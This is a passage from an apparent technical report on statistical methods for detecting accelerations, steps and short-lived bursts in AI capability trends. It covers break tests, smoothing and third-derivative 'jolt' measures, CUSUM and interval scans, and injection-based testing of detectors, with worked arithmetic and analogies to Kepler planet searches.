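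Suppose the true growth rate is 8 points a year throughout and the step is 6 points. After 1.5 years, the false extra slope is 3 × 6 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 6 points a year, so the fitted growth rate is 14 points a year. After 3 years, the fitted rate is 11.

The fit may also put the break in the wrong place. If the analyst lets least squares choose the date, the best-fitting line starts rising before the step, because small errors before the step are outweighed by a closer fit after it. With the old line still fixed, the best date is T/2 years too early, and the false extra slope is 8δ/(9T). Moving the break there reduces the squared error from δ²T/4 to δ²T/9 (own arithmetic, as are the figures in the table).

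| Years of data since the step | Growth reported, break fixed at the step | Break chosen freely | Growth reported, break chosen freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.0 | 3 months early | 18.7 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 6 months early | 13.3 |
| 1.5 | 14.0 | 9 months early | 11.6 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 18 months early | 9.8 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 36 months early | 8.9 |

Refitting the line as new models come out helps distinguish a real acceleration from a false one. A false acceleration shrinks as models are added and, if the break date is also fitted, that date moves earlier. With a real acceleration from 8 to 14 points a year, the later slope would stay near 14 and the date would be stable. The residuals also help, because a joined line with its break fixed at the step is too low at first but too high over the last third of the period, so the newest models will tend to fall below it.

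Analysts usually estimate the old and new trends together, which spreads the error over both lines. If the series covers S years before a step of δ points and T years after it, the apparent change in slope is (3δ/2)(1/T − 1/S). With three years before the step and 1.5 years after it, the fit shows an increase from 9 to 12 points a year, instead of the increase from 8 to 14 found when the old trend is held fixed. If there is more data after the step than before it, the fit shows a slowdown (own arithmetic).

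Separate lines avoid this error. Without noise, they would show growth of 8 points a year on both sides of the break and a gap of 6 points. But they estimate the new slope less precisely. If the old trend is known and the scores are evenly spread, the standard error of the new slope is twice as large for a separate line as for a joined one. For eight scores over 1.5 years, each with 2 points of noise, it is about 1.6 points a year instead of 0.8 (own arithmetic). Joined lines are therefore better if the analyst has good reason to rule out a step.

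Zivot also describes partial breaks, in which only some of the parameters change. For a trend line, the level could change while the slope stays the same. Comparing this model with one that fits separate lines before and after the break tests whether the growth rate changed or a step is enough to explain the data.

### A break test with 17 models

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used separate trend lines and a bootstrap to test whether AI models had suddenly become better at designing experiments. Their benchmark has eight machine-learning research tasks. The tested model proposes experiments, a fixed coding agent implements them, and the model interprets the results. A model's compute multiplier measures how efficiently it uses computing time compared with the best human expert. If the expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach some score and the model needs 10, the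 model's multiplier on that task is 2.

The researchers fitted lines to the logarithm of this multiplier for 17 models that were at the frontier when released, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. They tried a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side, then compared the largest F statistic with the largest from each of 3,000 resampled series without a break. They repeated the search with each model's ECI score in place of its release date, and again for a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of computing time.

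| Series | sup-F | Bootstrap p-value | Doubling before the break | Doubling after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier by release date | 26.5 | below 0.001 | 14.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Compute multiplier by ECI score | 14.5 | 0.003 | 15.7 ECI points | 4.6 ECI points |
| Performance multiplier by release date | 7.2 | 0.12 | 14.6 months (single trend) | – |

F is largest at GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, in all three searches. Faster progress on the ECI can't fully explain the acceleration, since the multiplier also began to grow faster per ECI point, as the second row shows.

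The result for the performance multiplier shows why the bootstrap matters. Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend because 12% of the resampled series had an F at least as large as the observed 7.2. An ordinary F test with the break date fixed in advance would have given a p-value of 0.008 for that F. The model with the break would also have had a better BIC, by about 4 points (own arithmetic).

The two multipliers differ partly because of their scales. Claude Opus 4.8 has a performance multiplier of 1.01 and a compute multiplier of 0.84, while Opus 5.5 has 1.14 and 2.30. A 13% better final result therefore corresponds to a compute multiplier 2.7 times as high (own arithmetic). This is plausible if scores improve slowly towards the end of a run, because a small improvement in score can then let a model match the expert's result many hours sooner. The acceleration in how quickly models reach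 a given result may be real, but there is no clear evidence that the quality of their final results is improving faster.

For the compute multiplier, the evidence against a single steady trend is strong. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 6.6 to 54 months before the break and 1.7 to 5.0 months after it, with no overlap. A one-time step can't explain this, because the multiplier rose another eightfold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 (own arithmetic). When the researchers fitted joined lines instead of separate ones, the median doubling time after the break fell from 2.7 months to 2.5. A small step at the break would cause a difference in this direction.

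The date of the break is much less certain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases, at GPT-5.4 in 20%, and at other nearby releases in most of the rest. Only six of the fitted models came out before GPT-5.2, and they are spread over about two and a half years. The multipliers were 0.12 for Opus 4.5, 0.28 for GPT-5.2 and 0.21 for GPT-5.4, so a slightly different result for one model could easily move the break.

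The errors are also not independent, because every model was tested on the same eight tasks and a single model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. An error that affects all models equally would leave the trend unchanged. But if newer models are unusually good at one or two of these tasks, the second line could be too steep, and resampling the residuals would not reveal it.

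Some of the acceleration could also come from developers letting their models think for longer, which is a real gain for users but may not continue at the same pace. The researchers generally used the highest reasoning setting available. For OpenAI's models this was "high" up to GPT-5 and "xhigh" or "max" from GPT-5.4 onwards. Anthropic's models went from a limited thinking budget for Opus 4.5 to "max" for Opus 4.6. Raising the setting from low to max increased the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 from 0.58 to 1.29.

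Data from 17 models also cannot show whether the change was sudden. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the residuals of the single line are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, but a gradually steepening curve would also produce this pattern. The search could not have placed a break at either of the two newest models, so it could not have detected a change of pace in the last few weeks of the data. Forecasts are even more uncertain. If the new trend continued for a year, the 95% interval for the doubling time implies that the multiplier would grow between 5-fold and 130-fold (own arithmetic).

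## Smoothing, derivatives and searches for short-lived changes

A search for breaks that requires long segments can't isolate a burst of progress lasting a few months. Analysts can instead smooth the series and calculate how the pace of progress changes along the smoothed curve, or search directly for runs of values above the trend. The direct search works much better for short changes, because calculating changes of pace magnifies the noise.

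### Fitting a polynomial to a moving window

A Savitzky–Golay filter smooths a series by fitting a polynomial, often a quadratic or cubic, to a short window of values. *Why and How Savitzky–Golay Filters Should Be Replaced* (Schmid, Rath and Diebold, 2022) describes the procedure. The analyst takes the values from m periods before a date to m periods after it, fits the polynomial by least squares, and replaces the value at that date with the polynomial's value. The window then moves forward one period. The polynomial's first, second and third derivatives at that date estimate the series' rate of change, its acceleration, and how fast the acceleration is changing.

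With evenly spaced data, each smoothed value is a weighted average. The formula in *A review on spectral data preprocessing techniques for machine learning* gives weights of −3/35, 12/35, 17/35, 12/35 and −3/35 for a five-month window. In the invented series used earlier, the trend rises by 1.2 points a month, and capability is 6 points above it in months 2 and 3. The values for months 0 to 4 are 100, 101.2, 108.4, 109.6 and 104.8, so the smoothed value for month 2 is 107.4. The filter keeps 5.0 of the 6 points, while a plain five-month average would keep 2.4 (own arithmetic).

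### Why each derivative is noisier than the last

Differences between neighbouring values are the simplest estimates of derivatives. Suppose the values have independent errors e₁, e₂ and so on, each with variance σ².

- The error in a first difference is e₂ − e₁, with variance (1 + 1)σ² = 2σ².
- The error in a second difference is e₃ − 2e₂ + e₁, with variance (1 + 4 + 1)σ² = 6σ².
- The error in a third difference is e₄ − 3e₃ + 3e₂ − e₁, with variance (1 + 9 + 9 + 1)σ² = 20σ².

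If the noise in each monthly value has a standard deviation of 2 points, the third difference has a standard deviation of 8.9. Real third derivatives would be much smaller. If growth began at a steady 1.2 points a month, a third derivative of only 0.017 points per month cubed, sustained for a year, would double the growth rate to 2.4. The noise in the third difference is more than 500 times as large as that derivative (own arithmetic).

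A longer window reduces the noise but also flattens short changes. The table, calculated for this report, shows how fitting a cubic affects the invented series.

| Window | Height of the two-month, 6-point rise after smoothing | Noise in the smoothed value | Noise in the third derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 13 months | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.084 |
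| 25 months | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.008 |

With a 13-month window, the noise in the third derivative is still five times 0.017, the value that would double the growth rate within a year. A 25-month window reduces the noise to 0.008, but that window is twice as long as the change. If growth stays at 2.4 points a month after the change, the fit recovers a third derivative of at most about 0.010, or 1.3 times the noise. The 25-month window also reduces the two-month rise to 1.1 points.

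Schmid and colleagues consider the Savitzky–Golay filter impractical for higher derivatives. It reduces some rapid fluctuations only to about a quarter of their height, and widening the window barely helps. Their replacement filters halved the noise in first derivatives while preserving peaks equally well. However, these filters need windows 30% longer to about twice as long, which is a serious drawback in a short capability series.

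The filter is least reliable at the ends of the data, where Schmid and colleagues found two to three times as much noise in the smoothed values, and false wiggles. They call it unusable for derivatives there. A fitted cubic also has the same third derivative throughout its window, so with a 25-month window, the filter's estimate of that derivative for the newest month is identical to its estimate for a year earlier.

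Even without noise, a third derivative is hard to interpret. With a five-month window, the third-derivative estimates for months 0 to 5 of the invented series are 3, −3, −6, 6, 3 and −3 (own arithmetic). The highest value comes in month 3, just before the rise ends.

### Orban's "jolt"

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes the third derivative as a sign that AI progress is feeding on itself. Orban calls it the jolt, and defines superexponential growth as growth with a positive third derivative. If C(t) is capability at time t, and each prime mark stands for one derivative, the paper's two normalised measures are

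J(t) = C‴(t) / C(t)

J_N(t) = C‴(t) C(t) / (C′(t) C″(t))

The first divides the jolt by the level of capability. The second has no units, so it doesn't depend on whether time is measured in months or years. The paper also allows for shortages of computing power, energy or staff by multiplying J by the share of the scarcest resource that is still unused.

The definition has a basic flaw. Ordinary exponential growth, C = e^(kt), has a third derivative of k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is positive. Its J is k³ and its J_N is exactly 1. A positive third derivative therefore doesn't show that growth is faster than exponential. Growth can even be slower, as the first row shows (own arithmetic):

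| Growth pattern | Third derivative | J_N | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic, C = t³ | Positive | 1/3 | Lengthens |
| Exponential, C = e^(kt) | Positive | 1 | Constant |
| Hyperbolic, C = 1/(T − t) | Positive | 3 | Shortens |

Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt is "necessary but not sufficient" for doubling times to shrink, but then describes shrinking doubling times as its direct consequence. Checking whether J_N exceeds 1 would be better than checking the sign of the jolt, but it isn't conclusive either. For example, adding a very small exponential to a straight line can push J_N above 1 while the doubling time is still lengthening.

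A simpler test would use the logarithm of capability. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line, and faster-than-exponential growth has a positive second derivative, which is less noisy than a third derivative. For an index such as the ECI, the normalised measures don't work because the zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 instead of 130 and shifted every other score by the same amount, J at that point would be more than four times as high (own arithmetic).

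To find jolts, Orban would smooth a series, fit a curve to it, calculate the derivatives and test whether the third is significantly positive for a sustained period. A "hybrid detector" then combines the ratio of peaks, the match to an expected pattern and the duration of the signal. The paper gives no formulas or thresholds for these three criteria. It tests the detector on artificial exponential, S-shaped and jolting series, and reports these results:

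| Noise in the simulated series | Power | Series without a jolt that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

Both rates look good, but they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real capability series, because the paper doesn't define low, medium or high noise. It refers readers to a code repository for the settings, but the overview page, Orban's *Research & Code Repository*, lists the simulation without noise values. "High" noise could be much lower than the noise in the ECI. The paper also compares error rates under different detector settings. If Orban used the same simulations to choose the best setting, the rates in the table are too optimistic.

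Even if the rates are accurate, many of the detector's alarms would be false when jolts are rare. If one series in ten contained a jolt, 68% of the alarms would be correct at low noise and 39% at high noise (own arithmetic).

Orban tested only simulated series, even in the case study of AI agents, and the paper says that validation must wait for suitable measurements. Its later statement that its "empirical explorations" support the hypothesis is therefore too strong. The simulations can show that a detector works on certain artificial curves, but not that AI progress follows one of them.

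### The claim that METR's data confirmed the hypothesis

In July 2025, a few days after publishing the paper, Orban wrote that METR had confirmed the hypothesis "in real-time", because the doubling time of the time horizon had fallen from seven months to four. But the two figures in the METR announcement that Orban quoted cover different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't show that progress sped up on any benchmark. Seven months was METR's estimate for its own software and research tasks since 2019. Four months was the median for nine other benchmarks, including mathematics problems, computer use and Tesla's driver-assistance system. Doubling times on those nine ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. METR called the rates of improvement "generally similar".

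METR's own series gave better evidence of a change of pace. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time on the original tasks may have shortened to four months in 2024. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, that estimate was based on only six data points. In January 2026, METR published an estimated doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which makes a lasting acceleration more plausible. However, METR still found a doubling time of 196 days when it fitted a single trend from 2019 onwards, although the fit was slightly less linear than before.

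If the doubling time did fall from seven months to four, that would be an acceleration, but it could be a single change from one exponential trend to another. Showing that doubling times keep shrinking would require estimates for at least three successive periods. The paper's formal definition is so weak that even a constant doubling time of seven months would satisfy it. METR's figures are therefore compatible with Orban's hypothesis, but they don't distinguish it from simpler explanations.

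### Adding up small deviations

Change-detection methods usually add values together rather than take derivatives. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up each value's deviation from what the analyst expected. Random errors tend to cancel, while a lasting rise keeps adding to the total. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) compares several versions for a series with a known mean. For a capability series, the analyst would first subtract the old trend.

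The basic version divides the total deviation by σ√n, where n is the number of values so far. It detects late changes poorly because it averages them with all the earlier data. In the invented series, a two-month rise after 30 ordinary months gives a ratio of 2 × 6 ÷ (2√32) = 1.1. Using only the last two months would give 4.2 (own arithmetic).

One remedy is to add up only the latest w values, but w must suit the size of the change. Romano and colleagues show that a 50-observation window quickly detects a change equal to one standard deviation of the noise but misses one a fifth as large. The expected signal-to-noise ratios are √50 × 1 = 7.1 and √50 × 0.2 = 1.4 (own arithmetic). A longer window could detect the small change but would take longer to detect the large one.

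E. S. Page's method from the 1950s restarts the total whenever it becomes negative:

Qₙ = max(0, Qₙ₋₁ + μ(xₙ − μ/2))

Here xₙ is the latest deviation and μ is the size of change the analyst is looking for, both in units of the noise σ. Suppose the noise is 2 points and the analyst is looking for a 6-point rise, so μ is 3. The table shows a hypothetical series with a rise in months 4 and 5 (own arithmetic).

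| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation in points | 1 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Deviation in noise units, x | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Page's statistic, Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 8, the method reports the rise in month 5. By month 8 the statistic is back at zero, so the analyst has to keep a record of past alarms.

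Romano and colleagues warn that Page's method has almost no power against changes smaller than half the assumed size, μ. If the real change is smaller than μ/2, each new value lowers the total on average. Their own algorithm solves this by running Page's method for every possible value of μ at once, which is equivalent to trying every window that ends at the latest observation. It can process a million observations in under a second, but speed hardly matters for a series of a few dozen models.

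Users can set the alarm threshold by choosing an average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. For monthly data, an average run length of 60 means a false alarm takes five years on average.

An error in estimating the old trend can cause a false alarm much sooner. If the analyst underestimates growth by 0.1 points a month, the deviations add up to 30 points after two years. Dividing by σ√24 gives a ratio of 3.1, even though the growth rate never changed (own arithmetic).

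### Scanning every interval

CUSUM methods monitor incoming data for a change. For past data, an interval scan is better suited to transients because it also covers intervals that ended long ago. After subtracting the trend, the analyst adds up the deviations in each interval, divides each total by σ√L, where L is the number of values in the interval, and takes the largest ratio.

As a rule of thumb, a scan can reliably find a rise of height δ and length L among n values if

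δ²L/σ² > 2 ln n

The left side is the square of the signal-to-noise ratio over the interval. The √(2 ln n) on the right is roughly the largest ratio that noise alone produces in a long series. Doubling the height of a change therefore helps detection as much as quadrupling its duration.

For the two-month, 6-point rise in five years of monthly data, the left side is 36 × 2 ÷ 4 = 18 and the right side is 2 ln 60 = 8.2, so the scan should find it. If the whole rise falls within one calendar year, annual averaging reduces the rise to 1 point and the noise variance from 4 to 4/12. The left side is then 1 × 1 ÷ (4/12) = 3.0, just below the right side, 2 ln 5 = 3.2 (own arithmetic).

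This condition is only approximate for short series. *Calibrating the scan statistic* proves that, for very short changes, a test with this kind of long-run guarantee would still have that guarantee after adding 100 to its threshold. A more cautious calculation limits the overall false positive rate to 10% by dividing that 10% equally among all possible intervals. The monthly series has 1,830 intervals, which requires a ratio of 3.9, and the scan would find the two-month rise at least 64% of the time. The annual series has 15 intervals, which requires a ratio of 2.5, and the affected year would reach that ratio only 23% of the time (own arithmetic).

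A basic scan uses the same threshold for intervals of every length. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011) shows that this is optimal only for the shortest changes. There are far fewer separate long intervals than short ones, so noise is less likely to produce a high ratio in one of them. The threshold for an interval of length L in a series of length n can therefore use ln(n/L) instead of ln n. In the monthly series, this lowers the smallest detectable rise from 1.7 points to 1.0 if the rise lasts a year, but only from 4.0 points to 3.7 if it lasts two months (own arithmetic).

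Thresholds that favour long changes can reduce the power to find short ones. *Calibrating the scan statistic* gives the example of a 1,000-value series, in which a single value needs a ratio of 4.14 in the basic scan but 5.09 in a popular length-adjusted version. The paper's own versions avoid most of this loss by giving up some power for intervals almost as long as the series.

### Recent methods for transients

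Two simulation studies from 2026 confirm that the best method depends on whether a change lasts. *Detecting Structural Changes in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression Models* (2026) compares a test for one permanent change with two scans over segments. The single-change test had more power against a lasting shift. When the shift later reversed, the scans had substantially more power because the two opposite changes partly cancelled out in the single-change test.

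To see the cancellation in the invented 60-month series, suppose an analyst correctly guesses that something changed at the start of month 29. The two-month rise raises the average of months 29 to 60 by only 0.4 points, which is 0.7 times the noise in the comparison (own arithmetic). The scan would isolate months 29 and 30 and get a ratio of 4.2 instead of 0.7. However, the scans in the 2026 study had an advantage because the segments they searched included the true ones.

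Some new methods let the analyst choose how much weight short changes receive. *Simultaneous Inference for Partially Observed Functional Time Series* (2026) divides its statistics by log²(eN/scale), where N is the length of the series and scale is the length of the interval. For a 60-month series, the divisor is 6.8 times as large for a two-month interval as for a 30-month interval. The paper suggests log²(C₀ + N/scale) for analysts who mainly expect short changes. With C₀ = 100, the divisor for the two-month interval is only 1.1 times as large (own arithmetic). The analyst should choose the constant before looking at the data, since choosing it afterwards would add another search and more false positives.

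Bastian and colleagues also give more weight to short, recent intervals. In one simulation, they monitored 100 series at once and shifted one of them by 1.125 standard deviations, three quarters of the way through 400 new observations. Their method detected the change in 76% of runs, compared with 23% for an older method. When the shift was 2 standard deviations, the average detection delay fell from 63 observations to 29. The older method did better in some other settings, such as when a small change affected half of the series midway through the period, which it detected in 66% of runs compared with 53% for the new method.

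They also tested both methods on air pollution data from California, where wildfire smoke causes temporary spikes. At three stations in 2018, their method flagged a spike in the summer, while the older one missed it and flagged only a later spike in the winter. These were the stations where the methods differed most, so the example doesn't show how often the older method misses a spike.

Their statistic uses the largest change in any single series, so a jump on one benchmark would not disappear in an average over all of them. But the simulations began with 100 observations without a change. At one observation a month, those would take more than eight years to collect, and few AI benchmarks stay useful for that long.

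A scan that is more sensitive to short changes is also more sensitive to bad measurements. It can't distinguish a two-month rise in capability from two months of scores inflated by a faulty test. It is also unsuited to finding a temporary rise in the level of a frontier series, because the rise appears there as a step followed by a plateau.

### How the methods handle each kind of change

The table assumes that the change is large enough for a suitable method to distinguish it from the noise. For CUSUM and interval scans, it also assumes that the analyst has subtracted the old trend.

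| Method | Step | Acceleration | Transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual averages | Often misread as an acceleration, because the gain is split between two years | Recovered, but dated imprecisely | Missed if it lasts only a month or two, because the other months dilute it |
| Savitzky–Golay smoothing with a long window | Misread as a gradual rise | Recovered, with a rounded bend | Missed if much shorter than the window |
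| Third derivative | Misread, because its sign changes around the step | Usually missed in the noise; a positive sign also occurs in steady exponential growth | Misread as several changes of sign, or flattened by a long window |
| Two separate trend lines | Recovered if there are enough models on both sides | Recovered, but the date may be uncertain | Missed if the level returns to trend; misread as a step if a burst leaves a lasting gain |
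| Two joined trend lines | Misread as an acceleration, because the lines can't jump | Recovered | Missed if the level returns to trend; misread as an acceleration if the gain lasts |
| Page's CUSUM | Recovered quickly if the assumed size is about right | Recovered with a delay, because the deviations start small; the alarm doesn't identify the type of change | Recovered if the alarm comes before the rise ends |
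| Interval scan | Recovered as a raised interval that continues to the end of the data | Misread as a late step, because the largest deviations come last | A rise in level is recovered if δ²L/σ² is large enough; a burst that leaves a lasting gain is misread as a step |

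## Testing a detector with injected changes

The formulas used so far to calculate which changes a method can detect mostly assume independent errors and a known trend, and they can't easily account for the selection of record scores. A test with injected changes can include correlated errors, an unknown trend and this selection.

### The procedure

A full test has six steps:

1. Generate a series without a change, or borrow a real one that probably has none.
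2. Add a change of chosen type, size, length and start date.
3. Process the result in the same way as the real data, including the index fit, the selection of record-setting models and any averaging over time.
4. Run the detector with settings chosen in advance.
5. Repeat these steps many times with new random noise.
6. Do the same with series that contain no change.

An injected change has to be added before the data are averaged. A 6-point change would be far easier to detect if it were added to a finished annual mean than if it were added to two months of the underlying data. *Scaling K2. IV. A Uniform Planet Sample for Campaigns 1-8 and 10-18* (2021), a planet-search study, similarly adds its artificial signals to raw brightness measurements, because signals added later would not show how data cleaning affects them.

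The number of repetitions limits the precision of the result. A false positive rate of 38% has a standard error of about 5 points when measured on 100 series and about 1.5 points when measured on 1,000 (own arithmetic).

To compare two detectors fairly, a tester can set their thresholds so that both have the same false positive rate, say 5%, and then compare their power. The tester should also report power for several sizes of change. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested a procedure for comparing the extremes of language models' toxicity scores. The procedure accepted a difference only if the estimate exceeded 0.10. It detected a true difference of 0.10 about 46% of the time and one of 0.15 about 80% of the time. More data would not solve the problem at 0.10, because about half of the estimates fall below the true difference, which in this case equals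 the threshold.

Average detection delay can also mislead when it leaves out the changes a detector never finds. For example, a detector that finds half of the changes after two months and misses the rest would have an average delay of two months.

The last two items to report are the errors in the estimated date and size. Among the changes that a detector finds, size estimates tend to be too high, because noise that makes a change look larger also makes it more likely to cross the threshold. In the earlier example of a two-month rise in annual means, a scan that found the rise would overestimate its height by a factor of 1.8 on average (own calculation). Zhou describes a real case in which a pilot study with 2,000 prompts suggested a difference of 0.28 between two conditions, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000 prompts.

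A detector's dating error can be measured only if the change happened at a specific time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tests a method for finding the point at which an AI agent's attempt at a task goes wrong. The simulated test curves include sudden drops, drops after a plateau, gradual declines and flat lines. The method reliably found the sudden drops and reported a drop in only a few percent of the flat lines. It could not pin a gradual decline to a single step, and the paper rightly attributes this to the decline itself, so more data would not help. Tests on capability series need a similar mix of shapes.

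### What astronomers learned from artificial planets

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars between 2009 and 2013. Software searched the data for the dips in starlight that a planet causes on every orbit, and a program called the Robovetter then classified which dips looked like the effect of a planet.

Christiansen and Clarke (2013), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I*, added artificial dips to the telescope's pixel data to see whether the processing preserved them. It preserved single dips almost perfectly, and a dip with an expected signal-to-noise ratio of 10 had a measured ratio of 9.96 (own arithmetic). *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (2015) describes how the pipeline could still miss a planet. After each detection, the software removed the data that had contributed to it and searched again,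 so one signal could mask another. A frontier series has a similar weakness, because one lucky score can hide several later models.

For the final catalogue, Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues added artificial planets to the data for 146,294 stars (*Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, 2017). They included many with long orbits and weak signals because these are the hardest to find. The Robovetter accepted 85% of the artificial planets that the search had detected.

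Measuring false alarms was harder because nobody knows which stars have no planets. Thompson and colleagues produced planet-free data in two ways. They turned the brightness curves upside down, so that real dips became rises, which the search did not pick up. They also rearranged the four years of data in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, which broke up the regular spacing of real dips but kept much of the noise.

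The Robovetter rejected 99.6% of the false signals in these data. Among weak signals with orbits of 200 to 500 days it rejected 98.8%, which sounds nearly as good. Yet Thompson and colleagues estimated that only about 37% of the planet candidates in this group were real. Their formula explains why:

R = 1 − (rejected ÷ accepted) × (1 − E)/E

Here R is the share of accepted signals that are real, and E is the share of false signals that the program rejects. In this group, the Robovetter rejected about 52 signals for each one it accepted. If those 52 were 98.8% of the false signals, the 1.2% it wrongly accepted would amount to 0.63 false planets per accepted candidate (own arithmetic). When false signals greatly outnumber real ones, even a low false positive rate can make a large share of the accepted signals false.

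E and R also depended on the choice of planet-free data. E was 98.5% and R was 24% with only the inverted data, compared with 99.1% and 51% with only the rearranged data. Neither version reproduced every kind of false alarm, so Thompson and colleagues thought the true values probably lay in between. These estimates may also be slightly too high, since the team had used the same artificial data to help set the Robovetter's thresholds.

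*Why Estimating $\eta_\oplus$ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that allowing for false alarms cut the estimated occurrence rate of small planets on long orbits by about half. Many of the false signals repeated about every 372 days, which is the telescope's orbital period and close to that of an Earth-like planet. Something similar could happen with AI benchmarks. Rapid progress makes them obsolete, so testers may be most likely to change their tests when a real jump is most likely.

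Kepler also shows the benefit of publishing both error rates. A stricter threshold raised the share of real planets among the weak, long-period candidates to 85%, while the Robovetter still accepted more than half of the artificial planets. After correcting for both rates, Thompson and colleagues got nearly the same total number of planets whichever threshold they used.

An average over all injected signals can hide important differences in a detector's performance. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) explains that injecting one artificial planet per star measures only overall performance. A second experiment, which injected thousands of signals into the data for each of a few stars, found that one measure of a star's noise separated well-behaved stars from badly behaved ones. For a capability series averaged by year, a tester would likewise need to report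 detection power separately for changes that begin in January and in October.

Unchanged series with only random noise are too easy a test for false alarms. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) tests a neural network that searches radio data for signs of alien technology. Its false positive rate was 1.3% on clean data and stayed near that level for four kinds of injected interference. For a fifth kind, the rate reached 62.7% at an amplitude of 0.5 but fell to 2.0% at an amplitude of 4, so testing only strong interference would have missed the problem. In a capability series, the equivalent of interference is a new harness or scoring rule that raises scores without any model improving.

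Inverting or rearranging the real data is less promising for AI than for Kepler, which had 200,000 stars. There is only one history of AI progress, and three years of it can be arranged in only six orders. Parts of that history may also contain a real acceleration, so simulated series are hard to avoid.

### Ho and colleagues' simulations

Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which AI progress suddenly speeds up. In their formula, capability grows at a rate g until the break date τ and at N times that rate afterwards:

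C = C₀ + gt before the break

C = C₀ + gτ + Ng(t − τ) after it

Ho and colleagues added random noise to the capabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units in their example. The difficulty of new benchmarks rose at the constant rate g throughout. The example has 30 benchmarks, 600 models with random release dates between 2020 and 2030, and a break at the start of 2027. They gave each model scores on a randomly chosen quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

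They then treated the scores as real. They estimated each model's capability with the equation behind the ECI, focused on frontier models, and fitted a trend with one change of slope, whose date was set by the fit. The method reported an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier slope exceeded a threshold.

The simulation uses a realistic amount of data. It has 60 models a year with about 7.5 scores each before any are discarded, and the real dataset has had about 61 models a year since 2023 with 7.4 scores each (own arithmetic).

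When all models accelerated and the noise was at its baseline level, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. This difference is fairly small, probably because the faster-improving models soon take over the frontier.

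Noise lengthens the detection delay by about as much as theory predicts. If models arrive at a steady rate, the standard error of the new slope after a time T is proportional to σ/T^(3/2), because a longer period includes more models and spreads them further apart. T must therefore grow in proportion to σ^(2/3) to keep the standard error constant, so eight times as much noise should lengthen the delay by a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4 (own arithmetic).

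By the same reasoning, the method should detect a fourfold acceleration in about half the time it needs for a twofold one, because the change in slope is three times as large. In the simulations it was only slightly faster, which surprised Ho and colleagues. The threshold might explain this. They don't state which ratio they required in each simulation. If they required a larger ratio for a larger acceleration, much of the advantage would disappear.

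Requiring a ratio of 2 would also make early detection depend partly on noise pushing the estimate upwards. If the pace really doubles, about half of the estimates will be below 2 even with plenty of data, as in Zhou's test.

### What an alarm is worth

In simulated series without any acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the observation window. (Orban reported 5% to 15% for a different detector and different simulations.)

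Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the method detects such a doubling 90% of the time. Both figures are assumptions, since Ho and colleagues report delays but not power. Out of 100 such situations, 10 contain a real acceleration, and the method raises an alarm in 9 of them. It also raises an alarm in about 34 of the other 90. Only 9 of the 43 alarms are correct, so an alarm means a 21% chance of a real acceleration.

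The table gives this probability for other assumptions, always with 90% power (own arithmetic).

| False positive rate | Prior chance 10% | Prior chance 30% | Prior chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 89% | 95% |
| 14% | 42% | 73% | 87% |
| 38% | 21% | 50% | 70% |
| 54% | 16% | 42% | 63% |

An alarm is therefore useful mainly when there is already good reason to expect an acceleration, for example because a developer has just automated much of its research. If the prior chance of an acceleration is 10%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 10% for half of alarms to be correct, and to about 1% for nine in ten to be correct.

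The absence of an alarm would be more informative, lowering the chance from 10% to 1.8%. But this depends heavily on the assumed power. If the method found only half of real accelerations, the chance would fall only to 8% (own arithmetic).

### Testing again every month

An early-warning system has to repeat its test as new models come out, and each repetition could raise a false alarm. If twelve monthly tests were independent and each had a false positive rate of 38%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 99.7%. Even at 14% per test, the chance would be 84% (own arithmetic).

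Real monthly tests share much of their data, so their errors are correlated and the yearly rate would be lower than for independent tests. It could still be far above the rate for one test. For example, an ordinary 5% test repeated after each of ten equal batches of data has an overall false positive rate of about 19% (own calculation). It is unclear whether Ho and colleagues' 38% applies to one test or to a period of repeated testing. If it applies to a period, it would already include part of this effect.

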